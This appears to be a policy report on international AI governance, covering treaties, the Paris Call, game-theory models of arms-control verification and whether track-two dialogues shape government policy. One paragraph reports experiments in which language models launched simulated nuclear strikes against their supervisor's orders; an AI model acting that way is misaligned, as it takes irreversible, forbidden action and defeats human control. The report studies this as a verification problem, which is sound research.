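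The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. It takes effect after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them Council members, and it binds only those that ratify. Parties must report to one another on what they have done. But Article 3 excludes national defence and lets a party exempt activities that protect its national security if they respect international law, so a government could ratify the convention without having to change its military AI programmes.

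The newest of these texts is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. French President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, researchers and company heads, most by video link. Six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also counts Japan as an endorser. However, dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen*, drawing on a French government statement, lists Japan only as a participant, along with the United Kingdom and the US Treasury secretary.

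The commitments are fairly specific for a declaration. Developers promise to publish what they know about their models' capabilities and risks, help qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and build in a way to stop them. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), evaluators are to focus particularly on cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical dangers, and loss of control. A public repository would hold the results that are safe to release. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm and plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. The Call is voluntary, and according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French statement includes neither a timetable nor sanctions.

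| Instrument | Who takes on duties | What it limits | Legal force | Who checks | After a breach | Do the parties threaten each other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START (expired) | United States, Russia | Deployed long-range nuclear weapons | Treaty | Each other's inspectors | Suspension, withheld data | Yes |
| Allied dialogue on AI | Nobody | Nothing | None | Nobody | Nothing to breach | No |
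| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | Undecided | Undecided, due by 2028 | Undecided | Undecided | Some do |
| Political Declaration | Endorsing states | Careless use of military AI | None | Each state, for itself | Nothing stated | Mostly not |
| REAIM summits | Endorsing states | Careless use of military AI | None | Each state, for itself | Nothing stated | Some attending do |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify | AI that harms rights; defence excluded | Treaty | National oversight bodies; reports to other parties | Negotiation | Mostly not |
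| Paris Call | Six states, ten companies | Dangers from frontier AI | None | Outside evaluators | Nothing stated | No |

None of the current instruments is both binding and military. The Paris Call comes closest to verification because it provides for outside testers, but they would test companies' models, and the published accounts mention no promise about how armed forces use those models. Official status also matters less than one might expect, since the Political Declaration differs from a good report by an allied dialogue mainly in that governments have endorsed it.

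### Why allies can do without inspectors

A small example from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, shows why democracies might reasonably leave out the parts of arms control that rivals need. Suppose Australia and Japan both test AI systems before their armed forces buy them. Australia has developed test X and Japan test Y. If they use the same test, each can accept the other's results and their forces can share equipment, but each would prefer the common test to be its own. The invented scores below show only how much each country likes each outcome, with Australia's score first.

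| | Japan uses test X | Japan uses test Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Australia uses test X** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Australia uses test Y** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Suppose they agree on X. Japan would be a little disappointed, but if it quietly went back to Y, its score would fall from 3 to 1. Australia would lose even more by leaving. Neither needs to watch the other, because neither gains by breaking the agreement, and the same is true if they agree on Y. Their dispute is about which test to choose, and it can last a long time.

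Talking helps a good deal here. If the two governments cannot confer, the equilibrium is for each to pick its own test with probability 0.6, since the other side then does equally well with either choice. They match only 48 per cent of the time, and each has an expected score of 2.2. If they agree on one test, even the country that gives way gets 3. A dialogue is therefore worth having even if it only helps them settle on one test, by tossing a coin if necessary. The Forum for Cooperation on AI does work of this kind when it discusses how to make incident reports comparable.

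Two rivals might promise each other to keep AI out of the software that interprets warnings of a missile attack. Each would like the other to keep the promise, but each also suspects that using AI there would give it a useful head start in a crisis, so it would do best if it alone broke the promise.

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
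| **A breaks the limit** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the limit, A scores 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the limit, A scores 2 by breaking it too and 1 by keeping it. So A does better by breaking the limit whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both end up with 2, when they could have had 3 by keeping the limit. A friendly conversation doesn't change this, because each side still has the same incentive to break the limit afterward.

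Verification can change the incentive to cheat. Suppose keeping the limit is worth 3 and undetected cheating is worth 4. If the other side detects cheating with probability *p*, and detection brings a loss *L*, the cheater can expect 4 − *pL*. Keeping the limit is then at least as good as cheating when *pL* is at least 1. If *L* is 2, the chance of detection must be at least 0.5, and if *L* is 4, a chance of 0.25 is enough. If *L* is below 1, cheating is the better choice even when detection is certain.

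*L* can be the loss of the agreement itself rather than a fine. If the victim responds by racing, the cheater's score drops from 3 to 2 in every later period, so a loss of 2 equals two periods without the agreement. Even with verification, if A expects B to cheat and B's cheating releases A from the promise, A does better by cheating too. Verification makes restraint possible, but the rivals also have to persuade each other that they intend it, and unofficial contacts between enemies can help them do that.

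The model omits false alarms. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse an honest government with probability *f*, and it suffers the same penalty as a government caught cheating. Keeping the limit is then worth 3 − *fL*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *f*)*L* ≥ 1. If *L* is 2 and *f* is 0.1, the probability of detection must be at least 0.6. If a secret lead in AI were worth 9 instead of 4, as some people who expect it to be decisive believe, a penalty of 2 would not deter cheating even if inspectors caught every violation. The model also treats each government as a single actor, which poorly describes Washington in June 2026, when the Commerce Department cut allies off from AI models that another American programme was trying to sell them.

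The assumption that neither ally gains by departing from the common test is too generous. A government that wanted to attract AI companies might agree to a demanding test and then apply it loosely, gaining the investment while its partner bore some of the risk. Allies in that position would have a milder version of the rivals' problem and would need some way to check each other.

### Why limits on AI are hard to verify

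For nuclear weapons, engineers found ways to raise *p*. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart with equipment that measured the neutrons coming from the warheads. Both sides could check the equipment, and physicists in either country would interpret the result the same way.

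Fujimoto and Benz argue that nothing comparable exists for AI. The nearest candidate is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to translate a neural network's inner workings into concepts people can understand. They consider it too immature to produce evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and they propose more research led by AI researchers, but the gap they describe is real.

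A rule that a human must approve every strike would be hard to verify. The same drone might fly under an operator's control or choose its own targets, and the difference can be a matter of software. An inspector who found the human-approval setting switched on would learn only about that drone on that day, and an update could reverse the setting overnight. Even after an attack, outsiders may not be able to tell how much a human decided. In November 2026 the German news agency dpa reported that experts saw no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, while activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had already appeared in some conflicts. Some of that disagreement is probably about definitions, but if observers cannot agree whether anyone uses these weapons, they will struggle to catch a government that breaks a promise about them.

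Military and civilian uses of AI are also hard to separate. Shaw and colleagues draw on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that restraint becomes harder when inspectors cannot easily distinguish military from civilian applications and when the technology is widespread in both the armed forces and the economy. The first condition requires inspectors to look closely, but the second means that a close look exposes much besides what they came to check, so governments refuse it. AI meets both conditions. Inspectors could instead count something physical, such as chips or data centres, but a count of chips shows how much computing a country could do and reveals little about whether it has put a model into a missile-warning system.

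Fujimoto and Benz add three differences between AI and nuclear weapons, taken from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments built the bomb. AI is digital and needs far less visible infrastructure. It also improves quickly enough to change while diplomats are still negotiating. The two-year timetable in Geneva illustrates the last problem, since any text the experts finish in 2028 will rest on elements they agreed on in 2026.

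A government might also break a limit without meaning to. Fujimoto and Benz cite experiments by Xu and colleagues (2025), who put 12 language models in charge of simulated decisions. In some runs, models launched simulated nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisor's orders. These were older models in invented scenarios, so the results say little about how often a deployed system would disobey. They do suggest that an inspector could not assume a military's AI systems would comply just because it had issued the right orders. In the rivals' game, such a violation would count as cheating, but the threat of a penalty cannot deter a government from a violation it did not choose.

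Fujimoto and Benz suspect that it is too early for AI arms control because governments are still working out what role AI should play in their national security. They point instead to confidence-building measures, which could make military AI research more transparent. The Paris Call's early-warning arrangements, under which signatories would alert one another to serious incidents, are a similar civilian measure.

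They also describe a harsher alternative, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. Under it, states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI. Fujimoto and Benz call this a prominent example of military AI arms control, which is a loose use of the term, since the scheme rests on threats and needs no agreement. It would raise *L* enormously but leave *p* unchanged, because a state must still find out what its rival is doing. A false alarm would mean an attack on a country that had done nothing wrong.

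AI can make other agreements easier to verify, and it may help warhead inspectors more than it helps inspectors of AI. Shaw and colleagues mention software that detects changes at sensitive sites in satellite images. They also mention "digital twins", computer models of a facility that could help nuclear or chemical weapons inspectors prepare their questions before a visit.

### What anticipatory arms control asks of AI companies

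If limits are hard to check after a technology has spread, one answer is to seek restraint earlier, before the technology takes a form that armed forces already use or that is hard to restrict. Shaw and colleagues call this anticipatory arms control. At that stage AI companies make most of the decisions, so this approach places demands on companies that older arms control placed on states.

On 8 and 9 April 2026, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies gathered more than 100 people from universities, governments, American national laboratories and the AI industry in Pacific Grove, California. The organisers deliberately chose Asilomar, where biologists met in 1975 to discuss the risks of combining genetic material from different organisms (recombinant DNA). They later published seven principles on AI in nuclear and biological security. One requires meaningful human control over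 decisions to use nuclear weapons, and another forbids AI that enables attacks on nuclear or biological facilities. Under the only principle that names developers directly, they "must contribute to anticipatory risk governance".

As the article describes it, companies would meet with governments and weapons specialists before releasing a model and treat the release decision as one that affects the spread of weapons. They would help set shared standards and thresholds for nuclear and biological dangers. The thresholds would presumably be levels of capability beyond which a model needs extra safeguards. Companies would also need staff who understand such weapons, and Shaw and colleagues report that few people are qualified. Some companies already restrict release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

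Acting at this stage makes verification easier. A company that keeps a dangerous capability out of a model, or refuses to sell access to it, restrains every customer at once, so nobody has to inspect the customers. This advantage disappears if another company releases a comparable model for anyone to download.

Companies also face the rivals' game among themselves, since one that delays a model for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that the market rewards speed, but their principles specify no inspections or penalties. They regard early engagement between industry and government as the best prospect for sound rules, and they report that several leading AI companies and a number of states have endorsed the need for the process to continue. Endorsing further meetings is much easier for a company than accepting a threshold that could stop a release.

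On the six points, the Asilomar process currently looks like an allied dialogue with a wider range of participants. Its principles are not legally binding. It differs from the allied dialogues in its subject, nuclear and biological weapons, where arms control has its longest experience, and in how much it asks of the companies taking part. A second conference is due in April 2027, with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab as partners. Its organisers say it must reach beyond people who already agree with them, because many of the firms and investors building AI do not yet regard nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility.

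## Do these dialogues change what governments do?

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, five years of track-two discussions that Brookings itself helped convene laid the groundwork. Organisers of other dialogues make similar claims about other policies, and outsiders need some way to check them.

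Scholars call the movement of ideas from unofficial dialogues into official policy "transfer". Ron Fisher, a conflict-resolution scholar quoted in *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz and Hashem, 2022), counts changes in participants' attitudes as transfer, along with concrete results such as a framework for negotiation. Outsiders can trace a proposal or a text but can rarely observe a change of attitude.

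### Four tests of influence

The timing test is whether the dialogue had the idea before the government did. A dialogue that took up the idea later may still have helped advance the policy, but did not originate it. Publication dates can mislead, because participants may discuss an idea privately for years before anyone writes about it.

The carrier test requires a person or paper that could have taken the idea from the meeting to an official able to use it. Dialogues among friendly governments pass easily because their officials and experts meet often. The wording test requires the policy to share something distinctive with the dialogue's text, such as an unusual phrase or proposal. A shared commitment to human rights does not count, because nearly every declaration on AI contains one. The necessity test is the hardest, because it requires showing that the government would not have done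 the same thing without the dialogue.

The "black boxes" that Pugwash scientists proposed before the 1963 test ban meet these standards fairly well, because the two senior American officials who credited the idea had no dialogue to promote.

The table applies the tests to five cases. Each starts from a policy that governments adopted. This makes the dialogues look more influential, because it leaves out the recommendations that governments ignored.

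| Dialogue and policy | Idea came first? | Carrier? | Wording matches? | Policy likely anyway? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue; Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Not for Washington; possibly for Beijing | Former officials on both teams | Partly | Unclear | Probably helped, did not originate |
| Quad Tech Network; Quad technology group and principles, 2021 | Narrowly | Australian government, its funder | On broad subjects only | Very likely | Little visible effect |
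| Social Contract for the AI Age; Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | No | A speaker from the treaty side | General terms only | Yes | None |
| Forum for Cooperation on AI; G7 Hiroshima process, 2023 | General ideas only | Officials at its meetings | General terms only | Yes | None on the launch, perhaps some later |
| Sydney dialogue; Australian AI Safety Institute, 2025 | No | Industry department, a sponsor | Partly | Probably | Encouragement at most |

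### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University began with a session on AI at a security conference that Tsinghua hosted in July 2019. Brookings then approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), about talks on AI and national security. The teams first met that October in Beijing. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest's charity, paid for the series. The teams had held 11 rounds by January 2025, in person or by video, according to Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States* (2025), the transcript of a public event with members of both teams.

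Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said that people in both capitals were talking about an arms race while their governments hardly discussed AI with each other. He hoped that norms agreed between the two leading powers would spread to others, as he thought had happened with nuclear non-proliferation.

Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on subjects such as the ways AI systems fail. Meserole considers these the most useful papers. They made it harder for either the Americans or the Chinese to justify skipping safeguards on the grounds that the other side's engineers did not understand the dangers and would skip them too.

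The teams also discussed invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon causes an accident, and deliberately left it unclear which country was at fault. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Even the first scenarios included AI and nuclear use, which Schneider said participants were able to discuss. The two sides sometimes proposed quite different scenarios, which showed each what the other feared.

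Both teams then worked on a glossary, published in August 2024. They compared how each government's agencies define a term instead of writing a joint definition. Qian Xiao, the deputy director of CISS, said that the joint glossary of nuclear terms published by the five recognised nuclear powers in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussions, had encouraged the teams.

The principle that humans must control nuclear launch did not reach Washington through this dialogue. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a US advisory body chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, advised the government to affirm "existing U.S. policy" that only humans can authorise nuclear use and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China, as The Cipher Brief's *A new warfighting paradigm* reports. Chris McGuire, who worked with the commission and then at the White House, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes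 and AI* that he proposed such a statement in mid-2021 and that Pentagon staff found the idea odd. He thinks they let it into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review partly because they had "bigger fish to fry". Britain and France made similar commitments that year.

Schneider's account suggests that the teams, who kept their discussions confidential, reached the subject of nuclear launch much earlier than they published on it. Fu and Allen (2020) gave the first public account of the dialogue, after three rounds, in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. (John Allen, a retired Marine general, was then president of Brookings.) They reported agreement that AI-enabled weapons need "appropriate human oversight or control" and should comply with the law of war, but did not mention nuclear launch. The teams' shared view on nuclear launch appeared in print by April 2024, in Brookings'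 *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. By then the American government had been seeking the same commitment from China for months, so the dialogue looks late if judged by publication dates.

It remains unclear whether the dialogue influenced Beijing. China first made this statement in Lima, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024). The Americans had tried and failed to get it a year earlier. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* reports that news stories before the November 2023 summit predicted a pledge, but the two presidents did not even set up formal talks on the subject. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was left to continue the discussion with Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official.

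The wording of the Lima statement is some evidence that the dialogue influenced it. In Lima the presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". American policy since 2022 has been broader, requiring a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the decision. The version Brookings published in April 2024 covers only the "final decision", so it is closer to the Lima text. But American officials could have arrived at the narrower wording themselves. It leaves both militaries more freedom, and McGuire thinks AI should be used throughout nuclear early warning, with only the decision to launch kept human.

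Several people could have carried the idea between the dialogue and the governments. Colin Kahl, who led the American team in its later years, was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy when the Nuclear Posture Review came out, so he probably brought the principle from government into the dialogue. On the Chinese side, Fu had the closest ties to official diplomacy, and Qian described a pool of nearly 30 experts who contributed even when they did not attend. Neither team has published an account of whether or how anyone briefed the Chinese leadership.

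The American officials who worked on the statement give the dialogue little credit. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that it took more than a year of negotiation. China was sceptical of American risk-reduction proposals, and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so agreeing would visibly set Beijing apart from Moscow. He calls track-two discussions valuable but says they cannot replace talks between governments. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, described the same history to ChinaTalk without mentioning any unofficial dialogue. He describes the result as the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting, and does not call it an agreement. Both men took part in the official effort and have reasons to emphasise it, but they were also in a position to know what influenced it.

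The dialogue could still plausibly have helped. Lawfare suggests that China may have shown "reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. The Americans also had nothing to trade, since they had already made the commitment on their own. Chinese scholars who had come to the same view in their own discussions could have recommended the commitment without seeming to pass on an American request. This is conjecture, though Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported signs that China was receptive a year before Lima.

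Forrest went further at the January 2025 event, saying that progress on human control of nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". This is hard to believe. By the time the glossary came out, three months before Lima, official negotiations had been going on for most of a year. The first six terms the teams discussed for it include autonomy and lethality, but none is about nuclear command.

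Some of the credit could belong to another unofficial series. In DefenseScoop's account of its 2024 meeting in Thailand, a former senior American official said that members "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues in government. The American team met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards. The former official also assumed that someone was collecting intelligence on the Americans at every meeting, and rather welcomed it, because a spy's report might reach Beijing faster. If unofficial talks did influence China's position, outsiders cannot tell which series was responsible.

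The official dialogue that followed the 2023 summit also shows the limits of this preparation. Brookings hoped in April 2024 that years of quiet work would help the two governments gain confidence in dealing directly with each other. They met in Geneva the next month, and Sullivan concedes that the session produced no significant results. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who directs its China centre, called the session "shambolic" and blamed poor diplomatic preparation. The two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda, which only officials could have settled.

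The dialogue probably made the Lima statement somewhat easier for Beijing to accept. But it did not originate the principle, and there is no public evidence that China would have rejected the statement without the dialogue. The experts arguably laid groundwork, but officials in Washington were also doing so from 2021.

Chinese accounts vary in the same way as American ones. An article on the website China-US Focus credits track-two channels with "laying an important foundation" for official dialogue on AI. Tsinghua CISS is more modest, describing track two as a supplementary channel whose expert consensus "can eventually support official talks".

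### Four cases among democracies

The Quad Tech Network published its first papers early in 2021, weeks before the leaders of Australia, India, Japan and the United States announced a working group on critical and emerging technology on 12 March. In September the leaders issued joint principles on how countries should design, develop, govern and use technology. Officials were probably already discussing the working group while the scholars wrote, since four governments seldom agree on one within weeks.

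The new group took up telecommunications equipment and supply chains, which were also on Rasser's list of areas where Australia should lead. But Australia and the United States had already acted to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G networks, and the pandemic had already made many governments anxious about supplies. Rasser's most distinctive proposal for AI, a shared research cloud, is missing from both the working group's initial agenda and the principles. Australia's foreign ministry paid for the network and could easily have passed the papers on, but it had already considered the subject worth funding. The network may have helped officials explain their policy, but there is little sign that it changed that policy.

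The Social Contract for the AI Age came too late to have prompted the Council of Europe's work on an AI treaty. The Council set up a committee in September 2019 to study whether a treaty was feasible. Nguyen and Pentland presented their plan in Madrid a month later, and the contract appeared a year after that. When Patterson presented the contract at a policy lab in September 2020, the committee also spoke there about the treaty process.

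The Council of Europe's treaty has neither the specialised agency nor the enforcing alliance that the contract called for. Both texts invoke human rights and the rule of law, but the Council of Europe has promoted those since 1949, so it did not need to borrow them from the contract. The lab may have given the committee some publicity, but there is no reason to think it changed the treaty.

The Forum for Cooperation on AI has better access to officials. Five of its seven participating governments (Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) also take part in the G7. But the G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima process in May 2023, the same month the forum first discussed generative AI. ChatGPT's release the previous November and Japan's decision to put AI on the agenda as that year's G7 chair seem enough to explain the launch.

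The G7's October 2023 code of conduct resembles the forum's 2021 report in some ways. Both favour a risk-based approach, and the G7 text treats certain uses of AI as unacceptable, much as Kerry and colleagues had suggested with their redlines. But the EU's draft law already contained both ideas, and the OECD had long been working on common principles, so the similarities do not show which of these sources the G7's drafters used.

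The forum had a better opportunity to influence policy later, in May 2025, when it discussed the Hiroshima reporting framework a few months after companies began using it. Officials who could recommend changes were present, so the discussion could have affected how the framework works even though the forum did not inspire it. To show that the meeting had an effect, the organisers would need to identify a change to the framework that one of those officials attributes to it, and they have not published one.

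Australia and other governments supported the creation of AI safety institutes at the Seoul AI summit, a year before the Sydney dialogue of May 2025. Australia joined the institutes' international network in November 2024, before it had an institute of its own, and announced the Australian AI Safety Institute in November 2025, six months after the dialogue. The government had therefore set the policy's direction before the dialogue, but had probably not yet decided to fund an institute.

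That delay leaves some room for the dialogue to have had an influence. The industry department, which supported the dialogue, is also responsible for the institute. The department's head attended, as did Jade Leung of the British institute, the obvious model, so participants probably discussed the advantages of having an institute.

However, none of the United States Studies Centre's three "prime candidates" for allied work was an Australian institute. Such an institute could study how to counter the loss of human control and assess products for risk, but the British one was already working on related problems. The dialogue may have encouraged officials who wanted to act, and its timing makes it more likely than the Social Contract to have had an influence. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim until someone in the department says that the meeting mattered.

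### When governments influence the dialogues

Governments also bring ideas into dialogues, which can make the timing test misleading. Suppose a ministry plans a new technology partnership and commissions papers on it from a university. The papers come out in February and the partnership in March. Someone comparing dates will credit the scholars, although the ministry gave them the subject because it had already decided on the partnership.

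The Quad Tech Network, which has close ties to the official working group, fits this pattern quite well. Such an arrangement can build support for closer cooperation in all four countries. When an Indian or American scholar recommends it, the advice sounds more independent than it would from an Australian minister, and the minister can cite it.

According to an article from the Japan Economic Foundation, ASEAN-ISIS, a track-two network of Southeast Asian think tanks that dates from 1984, has ten member institutes. The founding members are formally independent, but several newer ones are departments of their countries' foreign ministries. China's government also controls and funds several significant think tanks that take part in track two. When a ministry's own research department endorses the ministry's policy at an unofficial conference, no idea has passed from outside government into it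 in the usual sense.

Governments have good reasons for funding these dialogues. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, told Brookings that officials do not have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every question. Founders Pledge calls this kind of help a "diplomatic subsidy". The government sets a policy's aim, and the dialogue influences how the policy turns out. This is probably the most common kind of influence among democracies, and it is easy to overlook if one looks only for new ideas.

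### What research on transfer finds

Some historical cases are much stronger than any of the five. Lieberfeld (2002), in *Evaluating the Contributions of Track-Two Diplomacy to Conflict Termination in South Africa*, studied three unofficial initiatives that preceded the South African government's negotiations with the African National Congress (ANC). He found that meetings between white South Africans and the ANC from 1985 to 1990 directly influenced official decisions about negotiating and indirectly influenced public opinion and party politics. The ANC was then a banned organisation, so official contact was politically risky and information about it was scarce. Allied governments discussing AI have neither problem, so unofficial meetings have less to add.

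Paffenholz and Hashem studied transfer in the wars in Yemen and Syria for UN Women. They drew on 31 interviewees and 25 workshop participants, all of whom had taken part in, organised or funded official or unofficial talks. Most attempts at transfer had failed, mainly because official negotiations had stalled and there was nobody to receive the ideas. One participant in Syria said, "If there is no track one, it is difficult to see the end product."

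Organisers also communicated poorly, had irregular funding and rarely coordinated their messages to negotiators. Women were better represented in track two than in official talks, but they neither led nor took part in any initiative among the detailed examples of successful transfer. The people who ran these projects gave vague examples of success. They had a strong incentive to remember clear ones, so this is fairly good evidence that clear cases were rare.

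Democracies do not face the main obstacle that Paffenholz and Hashem found, because they have many active official talks on AI. This makes it easier for ideas to move from dialogues into official talks, but harder to detect when they do, since any idea raised at a dialogue is probably also circulating in several official meetings.

Paffenholz and Hashem propose that anyone planning or assessing transfer ask what is being transferred, to whom, and how. Few dialogues on AI among democracies answer all three questions in public. The Trilateral AI Experts Group, for example, addressed clear recommendations to three governments, but it did not publish a plan for getting them onto the agenda of the Trilateral Security Dialogue, where ministers meet only occasionally.

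The number of meetings is a poor measure of their effect. *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (Çuhadar 2009) traced four Israeli-Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem to see what reached negotiators. A later inventory by Çuhadar and a colleague lists 79 Israeli-Palestinian track-two projects between 1992 and 2004, and the two sides had reached no final peace agreement by the end of that period. Some projects may have helped interim talks or prevented something worse, but a researcher who studied only the best-known successes would form far too favorable a view of track two.

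The sceptics' most direct evidence comes from Asia, where states were trying to build regional institutions rather than end a war. *When does track two matter* (2010), an article in the Review of International Political Economy, uses interviews, documents and the author's observation of meetings to examine two of the region's most praised unofficial networks, ASEAN-ISIS and the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific. It finds little evidence that the networks caused the institutional changes that other scholars had credited to them, and persuasive evidence that their influence on officials had declined. It argues that unofficial diplomacy can change institutions, but only under certain conditions and less often than most accounts suggest.

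Feng (2018), in *Track 2 Diplomacy in the Asia-Pacific*, is more favourable. She credits track two with a major role in helping states cooperate in the 1990s and writes that its main institutions still have influence. The disagreement is partly about the standard of proof. People who knew and trusted one another may have helped states cooperate, even if nobody can credit them with a particular institution. The stricter standard seems right for the five AI cases, because their organisers or admirers usually claim credit for a specific policy.

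Claims of influence also gain authority through repetition. ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, states in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that consensus statements from unofficial dialogues on AI safety "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations". The report does not identify the negotiations or explain how the statements reached them, and the source it cites is a paper on promising topics for future US-China dialogues. A later writer could easily cite ITU as proof that the dialogues influenced governments.

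Officials could provide better evidence by publicly crediting a dialogue, but their governments would then lose some of the "total deniability" about outcomes that Edelman values in track two. Organisers could still make more use of the records they already have. For instance, the memos that the American and Chinese teams exchanged before their early rounds could show whether Chinese experts were already writing about human control of nuclear launch before the United States asked their government to endorse it.

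## Whom do these dialogues speak for, and how can they go wrong?

Participants in these dialogues speak only for themselves, but organisers often describe the meetings as conversations among democracies or like-minded states. A reader in Ghana, which is also a democracy, may reasonably ask who decided which democracies to invite.

### Who counts as a democracy

Singapore takes part in the Forum for Cooperation on AI (FCAI), and India is one of the four Quad countries. Freedom House, an American nonprofit, scores countries' political rights and civil liberties out of 100. Its *Countries and Territories* gives Singapore 48 and India 62 and rates both "Partly Free", while Japan has 96 and the United States 81. One party has governed Singapore since 1959, and Freedom House's *Singapore* (2026) gives the country one point out of four for choosing its leader through free and fair elections and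 one out of four for independent media.

Other indexes disagree, especially about India. The Economist Intelligence Unit calls it a "flawed democracy" and ranks Singapore 68th, below Malaysia and Indonesia, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines slides 11 spots in EIU democracy ranking* (2026). In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues count India among the autocracies. They also conclude that the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years, mainly because power has shifted to the president, although they find its elections largely unaffected so far. Under their classification, an organiser who invited only democracies would have to drop India from the Quad dialogues, and one who invited only liberal democracies would also have to drop the United States, which hosts many of the meetings.

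Many countries outside the FCAI, the Quad and the Trilateral Security Dialogue have better Freedom House scores than some members. Cabo Verde scores 92, the same as the United Kingdom, and Mongolia scores 84, more than the United States. Ghana (80), Botswana (75), Senegal (70) and Malawi (68) all score above India. Democracy Without Borders (2026) reports that Freedom House counts 106 electoral democracies. Even if EU officials speak for all 27 member states, at least 73 of the 106 are outside all three groups.

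Organisers seem to choose countries mostly for their strategic position or their experience with AI policy. That is defensible for a technical discussion of incident reports, which needs regulators who already collect them, but harder to defend when the resulting advice carries the authority of "democracies". Guest and colleagues point out that larger groups find it harder to agree, but that outsiders may see a meeting of a few powerful states as less legitimate.

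The absent countries would probably raise different worries. When Ebner and colleagues interviewed experts on Latin America for their 2026 report at the Geneva Graduate Institute, one feared the use of AI by the region's armed groups, and another thought its potential to help create new illicit drugs was badly underrated. Experts on allied defence technology are unlikely to start with either. The FCAI has discussed both Africa and Latin America, but none of its seven governments is from either region. A more balanced format is possible, as in the three workshops on AI governance that the New York office of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, and two partners ran in March and April 2026 for experts from Latin America and the Caribbean, Europe and Canada, according to the foundation's *Findings from the Workshop Series* (2026).

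### What the money can affect

A sponsor chooses the question, may suggest guests, and decides whether to pay for another meeting. The Australian defence department gave a grant to the Trilateral AI Experts Group, yet Warren and colleagues still criticised the government's 2021 AI plan for dedicating only A$29 million to closing the gap between Australia's needs and its capabilities. But complaints that the government spends too little on a subject rarely offend a ministry that works on it.

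Some of the published record of the Sydney dialogue on AI suits its sponsors, Microsoft and the Australian industry department. The United States Studies Centre calls for deeper partnerships between government and business and for procurement rules that bring new technologies into government, and Microsoft sells technology to governments. But the centre also recommends accredited risk assessments, which would probably cost Microsoft money.

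Omissions are harder to judge. The centre observes that AI companies are trying to lock in customers as quickly as possible, but it proposes nothing to help Australian customers switch suppliers. Readers can't tell whether nobody raised the subject because the day was about security, or whether participants avoided it out of politeness to their hosts, without Microsoft having to ask.

Funding can also damage a dialogue's credibility even when the funder has no influence over it. The Pugwash conferences lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom many Americans considered sympathetic to communism. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend foundations without strong ties to a political party or to a hawkish or dovish position. Publishing the grant agreement would also help, because outsiders could see whether the sponsor had a say over the guest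 list or the draft.

### What parliaments cannot see

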